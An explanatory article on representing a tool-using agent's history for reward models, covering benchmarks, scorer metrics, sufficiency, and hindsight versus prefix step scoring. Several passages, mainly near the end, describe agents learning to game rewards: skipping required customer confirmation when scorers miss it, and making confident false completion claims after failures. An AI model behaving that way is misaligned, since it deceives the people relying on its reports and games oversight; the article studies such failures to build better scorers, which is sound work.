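# How to represent an agent's history for a reward model that scores its trajectory

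## Agent trajectories, reward models and the measures used to compare them

A tool-using agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a web browser or a database, and reading what they return. A reward model scores a record of the agent's work, and developers use the scores to compare or train agents. A complete log is the natural record, but it can be long. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1,373 desktop tasks for testing reward models, and the median task took 121 steps, with a screenshot at each. Developers therefore have to decide whether to give the reward model the full log, a selection from it, a summary, or only the final state.

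### The record of one task

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern that many agents still follow. The model writes some reasoning, then issues an action, and the environment returns an observation, such as a tool result, a page's text or a screenshot. Each round is a step, and the whole sequence of steps on one task is a trajectory.

An airline booking makes a convenient example. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a simulated airline with 300 flights, 500 customers, tools for reading and changing its database, and a written policy for the agent to follow. Suppose a customer there asks for the cheapest direct economy flight from New York to Seattle on 20 May, with two checked bags. She is a regular member, so the policy gives her one free bag and charges 50 dollars for the other. The policy also obliges the agent to offer travel insurance, and to list the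 details and get an explicit yes before it changes the database. With made-up flights and fares, a correct trajectory could look like this:

| Step | Reasoning | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The profile will show her membership tier | Look up the profile | Regular member, one credit card on file |
| 2 | Now the fares | Search direct flights for 20 May | Flight A 180 dollars, B 140, C 155 |
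| 3 | B is cheapest; one bag is free, one costs 50 | Send her the details and the total of 190 dollars, offer insurance, ask for a yes | She agrees and declines insurance |
| 4 | She has confirmed | Book flight B with two bags, one of them paid | The new reservation |
| 5 | Nothing is left to do | Tell her the booking is complete | She ends the conversation |

The customer's replies count as observations, because she is part of the agent's environment.

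An agent could get this booking wrong in several ways, and the evidence for each is in a different part of the trajectory. If it books flight C, the fares in step 2 show the mistake. If it enters both bags as free, the evidence is the membership tier in step 1, since the booking tool does not check the allowance. If it skips step 3 and books without asking, the final reservation looks right, so the evidence is the missing step.

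Write the history after t steps as

H_t = (s_1, a_1, o_1, ..., s_t, a_t, o_t)

where s is the reasoning, a the action and o the observation. The task instruction, together with anything the agent sees before its first action, stands apart as u. The letters vary between papers, and s is the one to watch. In Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, for instance, it stands for everything accumulated so far, instruction included. The reasoning term can also be empty, since agents on long action-heavy tasks often write a thought only now and then. What sets it apart from the other two is that a thought has no effect on the environment. Delete every s from the table above and the airline's database comes out the same.

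### What the history leaves out

The agent's history differs from the environment's true state, E_t. In τ-bench's airline domain, E_t contains every seat, fare and reservation. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), which formalizes τ-bench, also includes the customer's hidden context, which covers who she is, what she wants and how much of it she has revealed. The agent has access to E_t only through tool calls and messages, and each observation gives it a small part. This setting is called a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the next state depends on the current state and the action, but the decision-maker receives only observations.

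So a fact can sit in the state and never enter the history. The Youtu-Agent Team, a group at Tencent, gives a clean case in *CUARewardBench* (2025). An agent had to compress an image to under 600 KB, and did so, but no screenshot showed the file size. A scorer reading the screenshots had no way to confirm the success. (This was one of 53 scoring errors that the team examined, so the problem was real but rare in that sample.)

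Conversely, an agent that skips the confirmation leaves the same database as a careful agent, and only their histories differ. τ-bench computes its reward from the final database and from whether the agent's messages contain the required information, so Yao and colleagues concede that full reward may be necessary but not sufficient for a good episode. Formal definitions of reward differ in their inputs. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) defines a search agent's reward as a function of the history and the last action, while *ProgAgent* (2026) defines reward as a function of the history and the environment's state.

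A scorer stands one remove further back than the agent. It reads φ(H_T), where T is the last step and φ is whatever procedure turns the history into the scorer's input. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, give each scorer its own function of this kind, and theirs range from a bare list of actions to a second language model that digests the observations. The output of φ is the representation, and there are a handful of families:

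- A full transcript keeps every step in its recorded form.
- Truncation drops part of the transcript by position, for example all but the last two steps, which in the booking would remove the fares.
- Step selection keeps the steps or screenshots that look relevant to the task, wherever they fall.
- A rolling summary is a text that a model rewrites at each step from the previous summary and the newest step.
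- A per-step digest is a short note that a model writes once for each step and never rewrites.
- An environment snapshot records the environment's state at one moment, such as the reservation table after the booking.

The snapshot is a function of E_T, not H_T, so it can contain facts the agent never saw. Designers also combine families, most often by giving the scorer a short text and letting it retrieve the original evidence. A representation is sufficient if a scorer can predict the correct score from it as accurately as from the full history.

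### Kinds of scorer

An outcome reward model judges whether the agent accomplished the whole task, while a process reward model judges individual steps. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of scorers for reasoning tasks, defines the outcome score as a function of the problem and the complete solution, and the process score as a function of the problem, the steps so far and the current step. Process scorers for agents don't always follow this definition. Some receive only the trajectory up to the current step, and others receive all of it, including the outcome.

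A step score can also mean either that the step was right in itself or that it made success more likely. The *CUARewardBench* team uses the second meaning and counts a step as correct if it raises the probability of eventual success. Under this definition, a needless second flight search is neither correct nor incorrect. The team largely left such steps out of its labels because annotators could not identify them reliably. Xia and colleagues also score steps by the chance of success, but they estimate it automatically by letting an agent continue from a given point several times and averaging the final rewards.

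Some scorers are trained on labelled trajectories, while others are general models prompted to judge. Xia and colleagues compared the two using an 8-billion-parameter model. They sampled five attempts per task and kept the one the scorer preferred. Over nine kinds of task, the trained scorer raised the average result from 52.7, for a single attempt without a scorer, to 61.5, while the prompted scorer lowered it to 52.1. That finding comes from small models of early 2025, though, and training can also reduce accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter scorer whose training data covered only 43 Chrome tasks reached 54.8% accuracy on *CUARewardBench*, compared with 59.6% for the same model before that training. The best scorer in *AgentHorizon* was a prompted model, GPT-5.5, which used tools to examine the logs.

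### Three uses of a score

In filtering, a developer runs an agent on many tasks, keeps the trajectories that the scorer accepts, and trains the next agent to imitate them. In best-of-n selection the agent makes n attempts at one task and the scorer picks the winner. (This needs a simulator or an environment that one can reset, since five attempts at a real booking would produce five reservations.) In reinforcement learning the score itself is the reward. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at the same task and turns the reward R_i of attempt i into an advantage,

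A_i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

and training then makes the actions of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely.

Training with a better scorer produces a better agent. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on desktop tasks, varying only the source of the reward. Across six combinations of agent and task domain, agents trained with their scorer succeeded on held-out tasks 3.3 percentage points more often than agents trained with the benchmark's hand-written rules, with a standard error of 1.15 points. For one of the two agents, held-out success averaged 31.6% with their scorer and 25.1% with an earlier one. Each domain had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks, so the exact margins are somewhat uncertain.

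### Measuring a scorer

To test a scorer, researchers compare its verdicts with labels they trust, usually from human experts. Take 100 trajectories, of which 40 succeeded:

| | Scorer accepts | Scorer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 32 true positives | 8 false negatives | 40 |
| Task failed | 16 false positives | 44 true negatives | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

Precision is the share of accepted trajectories that succeeded, 32/48 = 0.67. Recall is the share of successes that the scorer accepted, 32/40 = 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73, which is high only when both are high. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of rejected trajectories that failed, 44/52 = 0.85. Specificity is the share of failures that the scorer rejected, 44/60 = 0.73. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, here 0.77.

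Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for luck. Scorer and labels agree on 76 of the 100 trajectories. But a scorer that accepted 48% of trajectories at random would agree with the labels in 0.40 × 0.48 + 0.60 × 0.52 = 0.504 of cases. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance that the scorer covers:

κ = (0.76 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504) = 0.52

A kappa of zero means agreement no better than chance, and one means perfect agreement. Kappa is also useful for comparing two human annotators, because raw agreement includes matches expected by chance and so overstates their reliability. In *AgentRewardBench*, a second annotator agreed with the first on 89.3% of verdicts for one agent's web tasks. If both annotators passed about 42% of those trajectories, the success rate the experts reported for that agent, kappa is about 0.78.

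Precision and NPV depend on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose the scorer above, with the same recall and specificity, is applied to a weaker agent that succeeds on 10 tasks in 100. It now accepts 8 successes and 24 failures, so its precision falls from 0.67 to 0.25. Precision figures from benchmarks with different success rates are therefore not comparable, nor are figures from early and late in one training run.

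### Which errors matter for which use

When trajectories are filtered for training, a false positive does more harm than a false negative, because the next agent learns to imitate a failure. A false negative only discards a good trajectory, and the developer can sample more. Lù and colleagues therefore made precision the main measure in *AgentRewardBench*. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. On their data, the benchmarks' own hand-written rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, while the most precise model-based scorer, built on GPT-4o, had 69.8% and 83.1%. The model-based scorer had the higher F1, 75.9 to 67.1, but the rules are the better choice for filtering wherever they exist.

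Balanced accuracy can hide the same difference. In *AgentHorizon*, Qwen 3.6 27B scored 77.6% reading the log in one pass, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.7% inspecting it with tools. Qwen judged 93.8% of successes and 61.5% of failures correctly, compared with 65.6% and 89.7% for Gemini. Assuming every error was a wrong verdict rather than a malformed answer, these rates imply a precision of about 65% for Qwen and 83% for Gemini on the benchmark's 227 successes and 301 failures. A developer filtering training data would therefore want Gemini, but would lose about a third of the valid trajectories.

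In best-of-n selection, only the order of attempts at the same task matters. A scorer that overrates every attempt by the same amount still picks the right one, but in filtering, the inflated scores would push failures over the threshold. If the scorer gives only a yes or no and the developer picks at random among the accepted attempts, precision limits the success rate. Suppose every task has the table's 40% success rate and the scorer's errors are independent. Best-of-5 then succeeds about 65% of the time, against 92% with a perfect scorer, and further attempts add almost nothing because precision is only 67%. In practice, errors on the same task tend to repeat, which makes the results worse. Liu and colleagues warn that a scorer's accuracy may not match its results in selection or reinforcement learning, and recommend measuring those results directly.

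Reinforcement learning also uses the rejected attempts. Under GRPO, a wrongly rejected attempt gets a negative advantage, so training pushes the agent away from something it did correctly. *CUARewardBench* therefore treats NPV and precision as primary measures and recall and specificity as secondary, arguing that more sampling can make up for lost data but not for wrong rewards. False positives pose an extra danger in reinforcement learning, because if the scorer reliably accepts bookings made without confirmation, training will favour any agent that learns to skip confirmation.

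Accuracy is a misleading measure for step scores because bad steps are rare. Wan and colleagues labelled every step in 278 trajectories and found errors in about 500 of more than 5,000 steps. A scorer that marked every step correct would be about 90% accurate but would never find a mistake. Wan and colleagues therefore report precision, recall and F1 with the erroneous step as the positive class. Their 9-billion-parameter scorer reached an F1 of 38.0 on steps, compared with 74.2 on whole trajectories.

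## What the score has to depend on

Before choosing a representation, a developer has to decide what the score should mean. A practical way to do this is to list the facts that could change the correct score, and then check which representations keep each of them. For the airline booking, the list might look like this:

| Fact that could change the score | Final database | List of actions | Last two steps |
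|---|---|---|---|
| She got the cheapest direct flight | Yes | No | No |
| She paid for the right number of bags | Yes | No | No |
| She agreed before the agent booked | No | No | No |
| Her other reservations are unchanged | Only beside the starting database | Yes | No |
| The agent did not repeat a search needlessly | No | Yes | No |
| The closing message was true | No | No | Yes |

The full transcript keeps all six. The shorter records don't show whether the customer agreed, because they all leave out her answer, which is the observation in step 3. If the score depends on her consent, none of them is enough, however good the scorer is. The database is enough if the score depends only on the reservation.

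### End states and paths

For some goals, success depends only on how the task ended, so the correct label is a function of the instruction and the final state, Y = g(u, E_T). Booking the cheapest flight is one example, since any sequence of actions that ends with the right reservation is equally good. Other judgments depend on the steps the agent took, so the label is a function of the instruction and the history, Y = g(u, H_T).

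Only some side effects show up in the final state. A second, unwanted reservation stays in the database, but an email to the wrong customer doesn't change the reservation table. *CUARewardBench* defines success by the computer's final state, which must match the instruction and contain no unintended change that someone would have to correct. Stray clicks on the desktop don't count against the agent. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù and colleagues instead asked their experts whether the agent took unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, so an action could count even if it did no damage.

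Side effects are also hard to list in advance. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) wrote their scoring criteria from the task alone, so the criteria could not cover everything an agent might do unasked. They added a separate pass over the trajectory to look for side effects such as extra items in a shopping cart.

Finding such problems can be difficult even when the evidence is there, and extra evidence about the end state can make it harder to judge the path. Lù and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, a record of each agent's actions. They also gave it the final page as a screenshot, as an accessibility tree (a text outline of the page's elements), as both, or not at all. In all four setups, more than nine in ten of its side-effect warnings were false. The model found 59.1% of repetitive trajectories without the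 final page, but only 16.8% with both versions of it.

Rules about forbidden or required steps depend on the order of events. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) built a tool that extracts checkable rules from an agent's instructions and looks for violations in the trajectory. Some rules forbid one tool call from following another, and a scorer can check those from the list of actions. Others require every value in a tool call to come from earlier in the conversation, so the scorer needs the observations too.

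In one of their examples, a customer with seven reservations wanted to cancel two that clashed with others. The agent cancelled the right two and earned full reward on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, but the tool gave it 85 out of 100. The violations were fairly minor. The agent remarked that the new itinerary made more sense, wrote to the customer in the same message as a tool call, and didn't look up the reservations again after cancelling. The requirement to look them up again came from a plan the tool had predicted for the task. It seems doubtful that any of these violations should turn a success into a failure, and a developer who agrees has no reason to use a representation that preserves evidence of them.

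Unsupported claims are more serious, and checking them takes two pieces of evidence, the claim and whatever should support it. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, define four comparisons for customer-service agents:

- the agent's actions against the policy
- its statements about the policy against the policy itself
- its statements about what it has done against its tool calls
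- the data it reports against what the tools returned

A scorer can't make a comparison if the representation drops either side of it. Without tool results, for example, it can't tell a real fare from an invented one. *GroundEval* (2026) extends this kind of check to whether the agent had access to the evidence for its answer, including answers that something does not exist. An agent that tells a customer there is no cheaper flight has support for the claim only if it searched for one.

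Cao and colleagues ran three agents on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, four times per task, and had GPT-5 check the full transcripts. Besides the four comparisons, they required the agent to respect the customer's stated preferences and answer her questions. Between 27% and 78% of the benchmark's successes failed at least one requirement. Excluding these lowered Mistral-Large-3's success rate on retail tasks from 68% to 16% and Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 61% to 27%, which reversed their order. The researchers then read all 131 flagged airline successes and confirmed about 94 to 95% of them. This shows that few of those flags were false, but it doesn't measure how many violations GPT-5 missed. The figures also count any violation as a failure, however minor.

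The end state also may not show why a task failed. Rosset and colleagues give full credit for process to an agent that finds the right product but is then blocked by a login wall, even though the task fails. An agent that gave up after one lazy attempt would leave the same empty cart, so a scorer needs the trajectory to tell the two apart.

Path-dependent judgments don't always need a long record. *Reward Machines* (2020) studies rewards that a small finite memory can track alongside the current state. The consent rule needs only one bit, which turns on when the customer agrees to the details and off when the details change. If the agent books while the bit is off, it has broken the rule. A finite memory can count visits to the same state only up to a fixed limit. Someone also has to choose what the memory tracks before the task begins, and a bit for consent won't help if the agent unexpectedly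 emails a stranger.

### Sufficient representations

Let H be the history and Z = f(H) a representation of it. Z is sufficient for a label Y if

P(Y | Z) = P(Y | H)

for every history that can occur, with the task instruction known on both sides. In other words, once the scorer has Z, the rest of the history would not change its estimate of the correct score. This property belongs to a representation and a label together. A one-line note that the customer agreed to the final details is sufficient for the consent rule, but useless for checking the fare.

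An ideal reader never gains from compression. Suppose a scorer reads the summary Z and makes the best possible decision from it. A reader with the full history could compute the same summary, make the same decision and ignore everything else, so its best decision is at least as good. Information theory has a general version of this argument, the data processing inequality:

I(f(H); Y) ≤ I(H; Y)

Here, I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The two sides are equal exactly when f(H) is sufficient. The result doesn't cover a database snapshot, whose extra facts can help even an ideal reader.

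Real scorers are not ideal, and Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the definition to allow for this. They measure information relative to V, the set of predictors that a given reader is able to use:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V achieves when predicting Y from X. The loss is the negative log of the probability given to the true answer, and ∅ means no input. Their example is an encrypted message, which in principle contains as much information as the plain text because unlimited computation could decrypt it. For a human or a language model, it contains almost none until someone decrypts it. Processing can therefore increase usable information without adding facts. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features extracted from data, and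 *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes another measure of what an observer with limited computation can learn.

So if a scorer does better with a summary than with the full transcript, the gain must come from the scorer's limits. It may have missed a line in a long log or been unable to connect two distant steps. The summarizer may also have done reasoning that the scorer could have done with more computation. A gain measured with one scorer may therefore disappear with a stronger one. In terms of V, it disappears once the scorer can do the summarizer's work itself and then apply any of its usual judgments to the result.

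### When losing evidence is worth it

An insufficient representation can still give better scores than the full transcript if it is much easier to read. Of 100 hypothetical trajectories, 60 succeed, 25 visibly fail, and 15 reach the right end state after causing an unwanted side effect that the end state doesn't show, so they also count as failures. A perfect reader of the end state accepts 75 trajectories, 60 of them correctly, which gives it 80% precision and 85% accuracy. It can't do better because the end states of the 60 and the 15 look the same. For each of the 75, P(Y = success | Z) is 0.8, while P(Y = success | H) is either 1 or 0.

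A reader of the full transcript has the evidence to separate them but may misread it. If it is wrong on a share e of trajectories, its accuracy is 1 − e, and it beats the end-state reader only when e is below 15%. Assuming that it is equally likely to err on successes and failures, the results are:

| Reader | Accepts | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End state, no errors | 75 | 80% | 100% | 85% |
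| Transcript, 10% errors | 58 | 93% | 90% | 90% |
| Transcript, 20% errors | 56 | 86% | 80% | 80% |
| Transcript, 30% errors | 54 | 78% | 70% | 70% |

The crossover for precision comes at a higher error rate, about 27%. A developer who filters training data might therefore prefer the transcript reader at a 20% error rate, despite its lower accuracy.

Real error rates are close enough to 15% for this to matter. The scorer that Rosset and colleagues built, which examines every screenshot as well as the actions, disagreed with human verdicts on success in 19% of cases on one set of web trajectories and 12% on another. It was mostly too strict, rejecting about a third of the successes in both sets but accepting only 1% and 8% of the failures. At those rates, its accuracy in the worked example would be 78 to 80%, lower than the end-state reader's, and its precision would be 93 to 99%. These figures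 are probably too high, because they assume that hidden side effects are no harder to catch than ordinary failures.

The crossover for accuracy equals the share of trajectories that end in the right state but fail because of the path. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, that share was between 16% and 52% of runs, depending on the agent and the domain. If all their requirements count, even a fairly unreliable reader of transcripts would beat a perfect check of the end state. If only serious side effects count, the share could be much smaller, and the end-state check would be harder to beat.

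The developer can also combine the two. Suppose a perfect end-state check removes the 25 visible failures and the transcript reader judges only the other 75. The combination then makes 75e errors per 100 trajectories, which is fewer than the end-state check alone makes whenever e is below 20%.

### Scoring a step before or after its consequences

For step scores, the developer also has to decide whether the scorer uses only the record up to the step in question (prefix scoring) or the whole trajectory (hindsight scoring). In the booking, looking up the customer's profile might seem like a detour under prefix scoring, because the agent doesn't use her membership tier to price the bags until step 3.

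The right choice depends partly on the label. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), which deals with step-by-step solutions to problems, defines the quality of a partial solution as the probability of eventual success,

q_t = P(final answer correct | x, s_≤t)

where x is the problem and s_≤t the steps so far. The prefix is sufficient for q_t by definition. But *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (2026) defines a step's reward as r_P(τ_<t, a_t, τ_>t), a function of what came before the action, the action itself and everything after it. A prefix is generally not sufficient for that.

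In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much seeing the later steps changes a scorer's judgments. They used 167 trajectories, with 2,849 actions in total, from ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent controls with text commands. The scorers were six models that return a number between zero and one. The paper gives the most detail on JEV, a commercial model built for such decisions. For each action, the researchers asked the scorers whether it had made a useful contribution to the goal, and varied only which part of the trajectory was visible.

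The shortest version ended with the action, the next added the observation that followed, and the others also included 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the remaining trajectory. The researchers ranked the actions within each trajectory by score and measured how far each one moved from its rank in the shortest version. With JEV, adding the immediate observation moved actions by 1.95 positions on average, and adding the full trajectory moved them by 3.30. This is a large change, since an average trajectory had 17 actions and two random orderings of 17 items differ by about 5.6 positions per item.

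A shift in rank doesn't show that the new ranking is better, but one of their examples suggests why it might be. The task was to put a heated mug in a cabinet. The agent put the mug there cold in step 6, took it out again, heated it in the microwave in step 10 and put it back in step 12. JEV's scores for some of the steps were:

| Step | Prefix | With observation | 25% of the rest | 50% | 75% | 100% |
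|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Look around again | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 6. Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 8. Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 9. Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 10. Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

When shown only the prefix, JEV scored the premature step higher than the necessary ones, and adding the immediate observation made this mistake worse. The score for opening the microwave rose only when the visible part of the trajectory included the heating. The second look around was useless however much of the trajectory was visible, and its score hardly changed. Even with the whole trajectory visible, the premature step still scored 0.60, above the 0.50 for going to the microwave.

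Better evidence comes from training. Liu and colleagues added JEV's step scores to the outcome reward while training a 1.5-billion-parameter agent, and compared two questions. One asked whether the action had helped, and the other asked whether the task would succeed after it. The table gives the agent's success rates on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop:

| Step scores used in training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
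|---|---|---|
| None, outcome reward only | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Prefix, "will the task succeed?" | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Prefix, "did the action help?" | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Hindsight, "will the task succeed?" | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Hindsight, "did the action help?" | 82.9% | 71.4% |

Hindsight was best when the question was about the action's contribution, but when the question was about success, it was worse on ALFWorld than no step scores. Once the scorer can see how the task ended, the question about success has nearly the same answer for every step. On a separate set of 462 trajectories, JEV scored actions that completed a subgoal higher than actions that changed nothing, by only 0.05 when the question was about success and by 0.36 when it was about the action's contribution. The distinction matters because good steps occur in failed runs and bad steps in successful ones. *CUARewardBench* deliberately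 includes labelled examples of both.

These results have some weaknesses. The outcome-only figures come from an earlier paper by another group, and the averages are over repeated evaluations of each trained agent, not repeated training runs. No task allowed more than 30 actions. On a log with hundreds of steps, showing the scorer everything that came later would make its input much longer, and the benefit could shrink.

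A scorer can't use later steps when its score has to influence what the agent does next. In beam search, for example, the scorer picks which of several partial trajectories to extend before their later steps exist. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) covers this case for data-analysis agents with a scorer that reads the history and the current step. A scorer that can block a risky action has even less information, because it must score the action before the environment responds.

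In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the episode is over before the agent learns from it, so the score can depend on how the episode ended. *RELACE* (2026) compares each action's probability under the agent's model with and without the final observation in the context. It uses the final observation only for training. Step labels averaged over several continuations, like those of Xia and colleagues, also depend on what happens later, but only to train the scorer. The scorer learns what usually follows from a given position, but has no access to what will follow in the trajectory it is scoring.

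## Full transcripts: which parts of each step to include

A developer who keeps every step still has to choose which fields the scorer reads. Besides the reasoning, action and observation, web agent logs usually include the current page's URL, and most trajectories end with a final answer to the user. Dropping a field saves space, especially for observations, because a web page's text is usually much longer than the click that opened it.

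### Removing fields from a trained scorer

Xia and colleagues measured what each field contributes to the scorer they trained for best-of-5 selection. Its default input is the reasoning, the actions and every observation except the one after the last action. One variant added that last observation, and three others left out the observations, the reasoning or both. The table shows the agent's score on the attempts each version picked, and its score with a single attempt and no scorer. SciWorld and BabyAI are simulated environments like ALFWorld, while Jericho, PDDL and Maze are text games. Scores are the average percentage of a task completed, except for Maze, where they are the percentage of mazes solved.

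| Task (number of test tasks) | No scorer | Default | Last observation added | No observations | No reasoning | Actions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (200) | 57.8 | 62.4 | 62.4 | 63.7 | 62.0 | 62.4 |
| ALFWorld (134) | 51.1 | 67.7 | 66.7 | 68.0 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| SciWorld (90) | 48.5 | 50.1 | 52.2 | 43.4 | 48.7 | 45.7 |
| BabyAI (112) | 52.1 | 70.6 | 73.3 | 71.3 | 71.1 | 69.1 |
| Jericho (20) | 22.5 | 30.0 | 30.6 | 23.4 | 32.1 | 22.1 |
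| PDDL (60) | 37.7 | 33.3 | 32.2 | 31.0 | 30.2 | 25.4 |
| Maze (25) | 52.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 88.0 | 84.0 | 44.0 |
| ToolQuery (60) | 76.1 | 82.1 | 82.2 | 83.0 | 82.9 | 83.2 |
| ToolOperation (40) | 41.6 | 43.9 | 43.9 | 43.9 | 44.9 | 39.4 |
| Overall | 52.7 | 61.5 | 62.0 | 61.2 | 61.1 | 58.3 |

Xia and colleagues conclude that the scorer relies mainly on the actions, and that a developer could speed up training and scoring by using only the actions. The overall scores partly support this. Removing either the observations or the reasoning lowers the score by less than half a point, but removing both lowers it by 3.2 points. The actions-only scorer improves on a single attempt by 5.6 points, compared with 8.8 for the default scorer.

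But the overall score weights each kind of task by its number of test tasks. WebShop and ALFWorld make up 45% of the total, and neither depends much on the missing fields. If all nine kinds of task count equally, the default scorer adds 9.0 points to a single attempt, while the actions-only scorer adds 2.0.

The largest loss is on Maze, where the default scorer's picks solve 20 of the 25 mazes and the actions-only scorer's picks solve 11. The agent solves 13 with a single attempt, so using the actions-only scorer is worse than using no scorer. Removing only the observations gives 22 solved mazes, and removing only the reasoning gives 21. The scorer seems to need only one of the two fields here, perhaps because the agent's reasoning repeats where it is in the maze. The drop of nine mazes is probably not luck, though the differences of one or two easily could be.

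On Jericho, the reasoning doesn't make up for missing observations. Removing the observations lowers the score from 30.0 to 23.4, which eliminates most of the scorer's benefit, while removing the reasoning raises the score slightly. Jericho's 20 games are too few to prove much, but SciWorld's 90 tasks show the same pattern, with the scorer getting 43.4 without observations, compared with 48.5 for a single attempt. PDDL differs because even the default scorer does worse than a single attempt.

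So the conclusion about actions holds for shopping, simple household tasks and tool queries, but fails on at least three of the nine kinds of task. The experiment also favours actions in a way that many applications don't. In a simulator where each action always has the same effect, the final state is a function of the starting state and the actions:

E_T = F(E_0, a_1, ..., a_T)

The actions are then enough to determine any label that depends on the end state, provided the scorer has E_0 and can infer F. A trained scorer can learn some of F from its training data. On a live website, E_0 includes prices and availability that change daily, and F includes pop-ups, slow pages and blocked logins, so the scorer can infer much less from a list of actions.

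Adding the last observation raised the overall score by only 0.5 points. Xia and colleagues suggest that the scorer may be able to infer an action's result without seeing it. That is plausible for a scorer trained on similar tasks, but it doesn't justify leaving out the last observation in other settings. If the agent's last tool call makes a booking, only the observation after it shows whether the booking went through.

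### URLs and action histories on live websites

Logeswaran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-Grained Evaluation*, tested a prompted judge on real websites. Their benchmark has 120 booking tasks on 20 travel sites. A model first breaks each task into constraints, such as the location, the dates and the number of guests. The judge then checks each constraint against the final page, and the task counts as a success only if all of them hold. The researchers started with the final screenshot alone, then added the URL, and then the history of actions. The table gives the success rates that the judge assigned to three agents:

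| Agent | Screenshot | With URL | With action history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use | 12.6% | 16.8% | 21.8% |
| Llama 405B, prompted | 19.0% | 22.5% | 23.3% |
| Mistral 24B, fine-tuned | 25.0% | 29.9% | 30.0% |

These are the judge's scores for the agents, so a higher number doesn't mean that the judge was more accurate. Logeswaran and colleagues defend the increase from the URL with an example in which a car-rental site blocked the agent with a captcha, so the screenshot didn't show what it had searched for. The URL still contained the rental type, San Francisco and the dates, so the agent had set those constraints correctly. This is a good reason to include the URL, but the URL shows only which search the agent reached, and the agent still hadn't rented a car.

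They attribute the increase from the action history to judge errors. When the history contained an action that typed "New York" into a field, the judge often counted the text as entered, whether or not the page had accepted it. They also say, without giving figures, that the judge's verdicts agreed less well with human evaluation when the history was included. Some of the increase could be legitimate, because an action history can show a setting that has scrolled out of view.

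The history added 5.0 points to Claude's success rate but only 0.1 to Mistral's, which narrowed the gap between them from 13.1 points to 8.2. Mistral's average share of satisfied constraints fell slightly, from 60.2% to 58.8%. A developer who compares agents using a judge that sees the history could therefore end up measuring how convincing their action logs look.

*WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of desktop tasks, reports a similar error with a different judge. The judge gave false positives when an action seemed to succeed in the history but another window covered the part of the screen where the result would have appeared. It gave false negatives when the agent reached the right state and then minimized or switched the window, so the screenshot no longer showed it. Such errors were uncommon, since the judge's kappa with human annotators was 0.87 over 518 intermediate checkpoints, but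 they are still a reason to record an observation immediately after each action, before a later action can hide the result.

### Claims and evidence

The agent writes the reasoning, the action and the final answer. These fields show what it intended, attempted and told the user, but they are only claims about what happened. The observation and the URL come from the environment, so they can be evidence for or against those claims.

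| Field | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | What the agent wrote before acting | Whether any of it is true |
| Action | Which call the agent made, with which inputs | Whether the call worked |
| Observation | What the environment returned | Anything the environment didn't return |
| URL | Which page the agent reached, often with its search settings | Whether the site completed the request |
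| Final answer | What the agent told the user | Whether it is accurate |

Whether a field is evidence or the thing being judged depends on what the scorer is checking. If a rule forbids the agent from calling the refund tool, the recorded call is the evidence of a violation. If the user asked for the price of a flight, the scorer judges the final answer, using the search results as evidence. Observations can also be wrong, for example when a page is out of date or contains a seller's advertising.

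Bayes' rule makes the difference in strength precise. The odds of success after reading a piece of text x are

P(success | x) / P(failure | x) = [P(success) / P(failure)] × [P(x | success) / P(x | failure)]

Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of bookings, and it writes "the booking is complete" after 98% of its successes and 90% of its failures. Reading that sentence should raise the estimated chance of success only from 40% to 42%. Suppose also that the booking tool returns a reservation with the correct details in 98% of successes and 5% of failures. Reading the reservation should raise the estimate from 40% to 93%. A judge that treats the agent's sentence and the reservation as equally strong evidence will accept too many failures.

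In reinforcement learning, an agent rewarded for confident claims will make them more often after failures, so the claims become even less informative. The agent can't change a tool's output as easily unless it has access to the tool's code or data.

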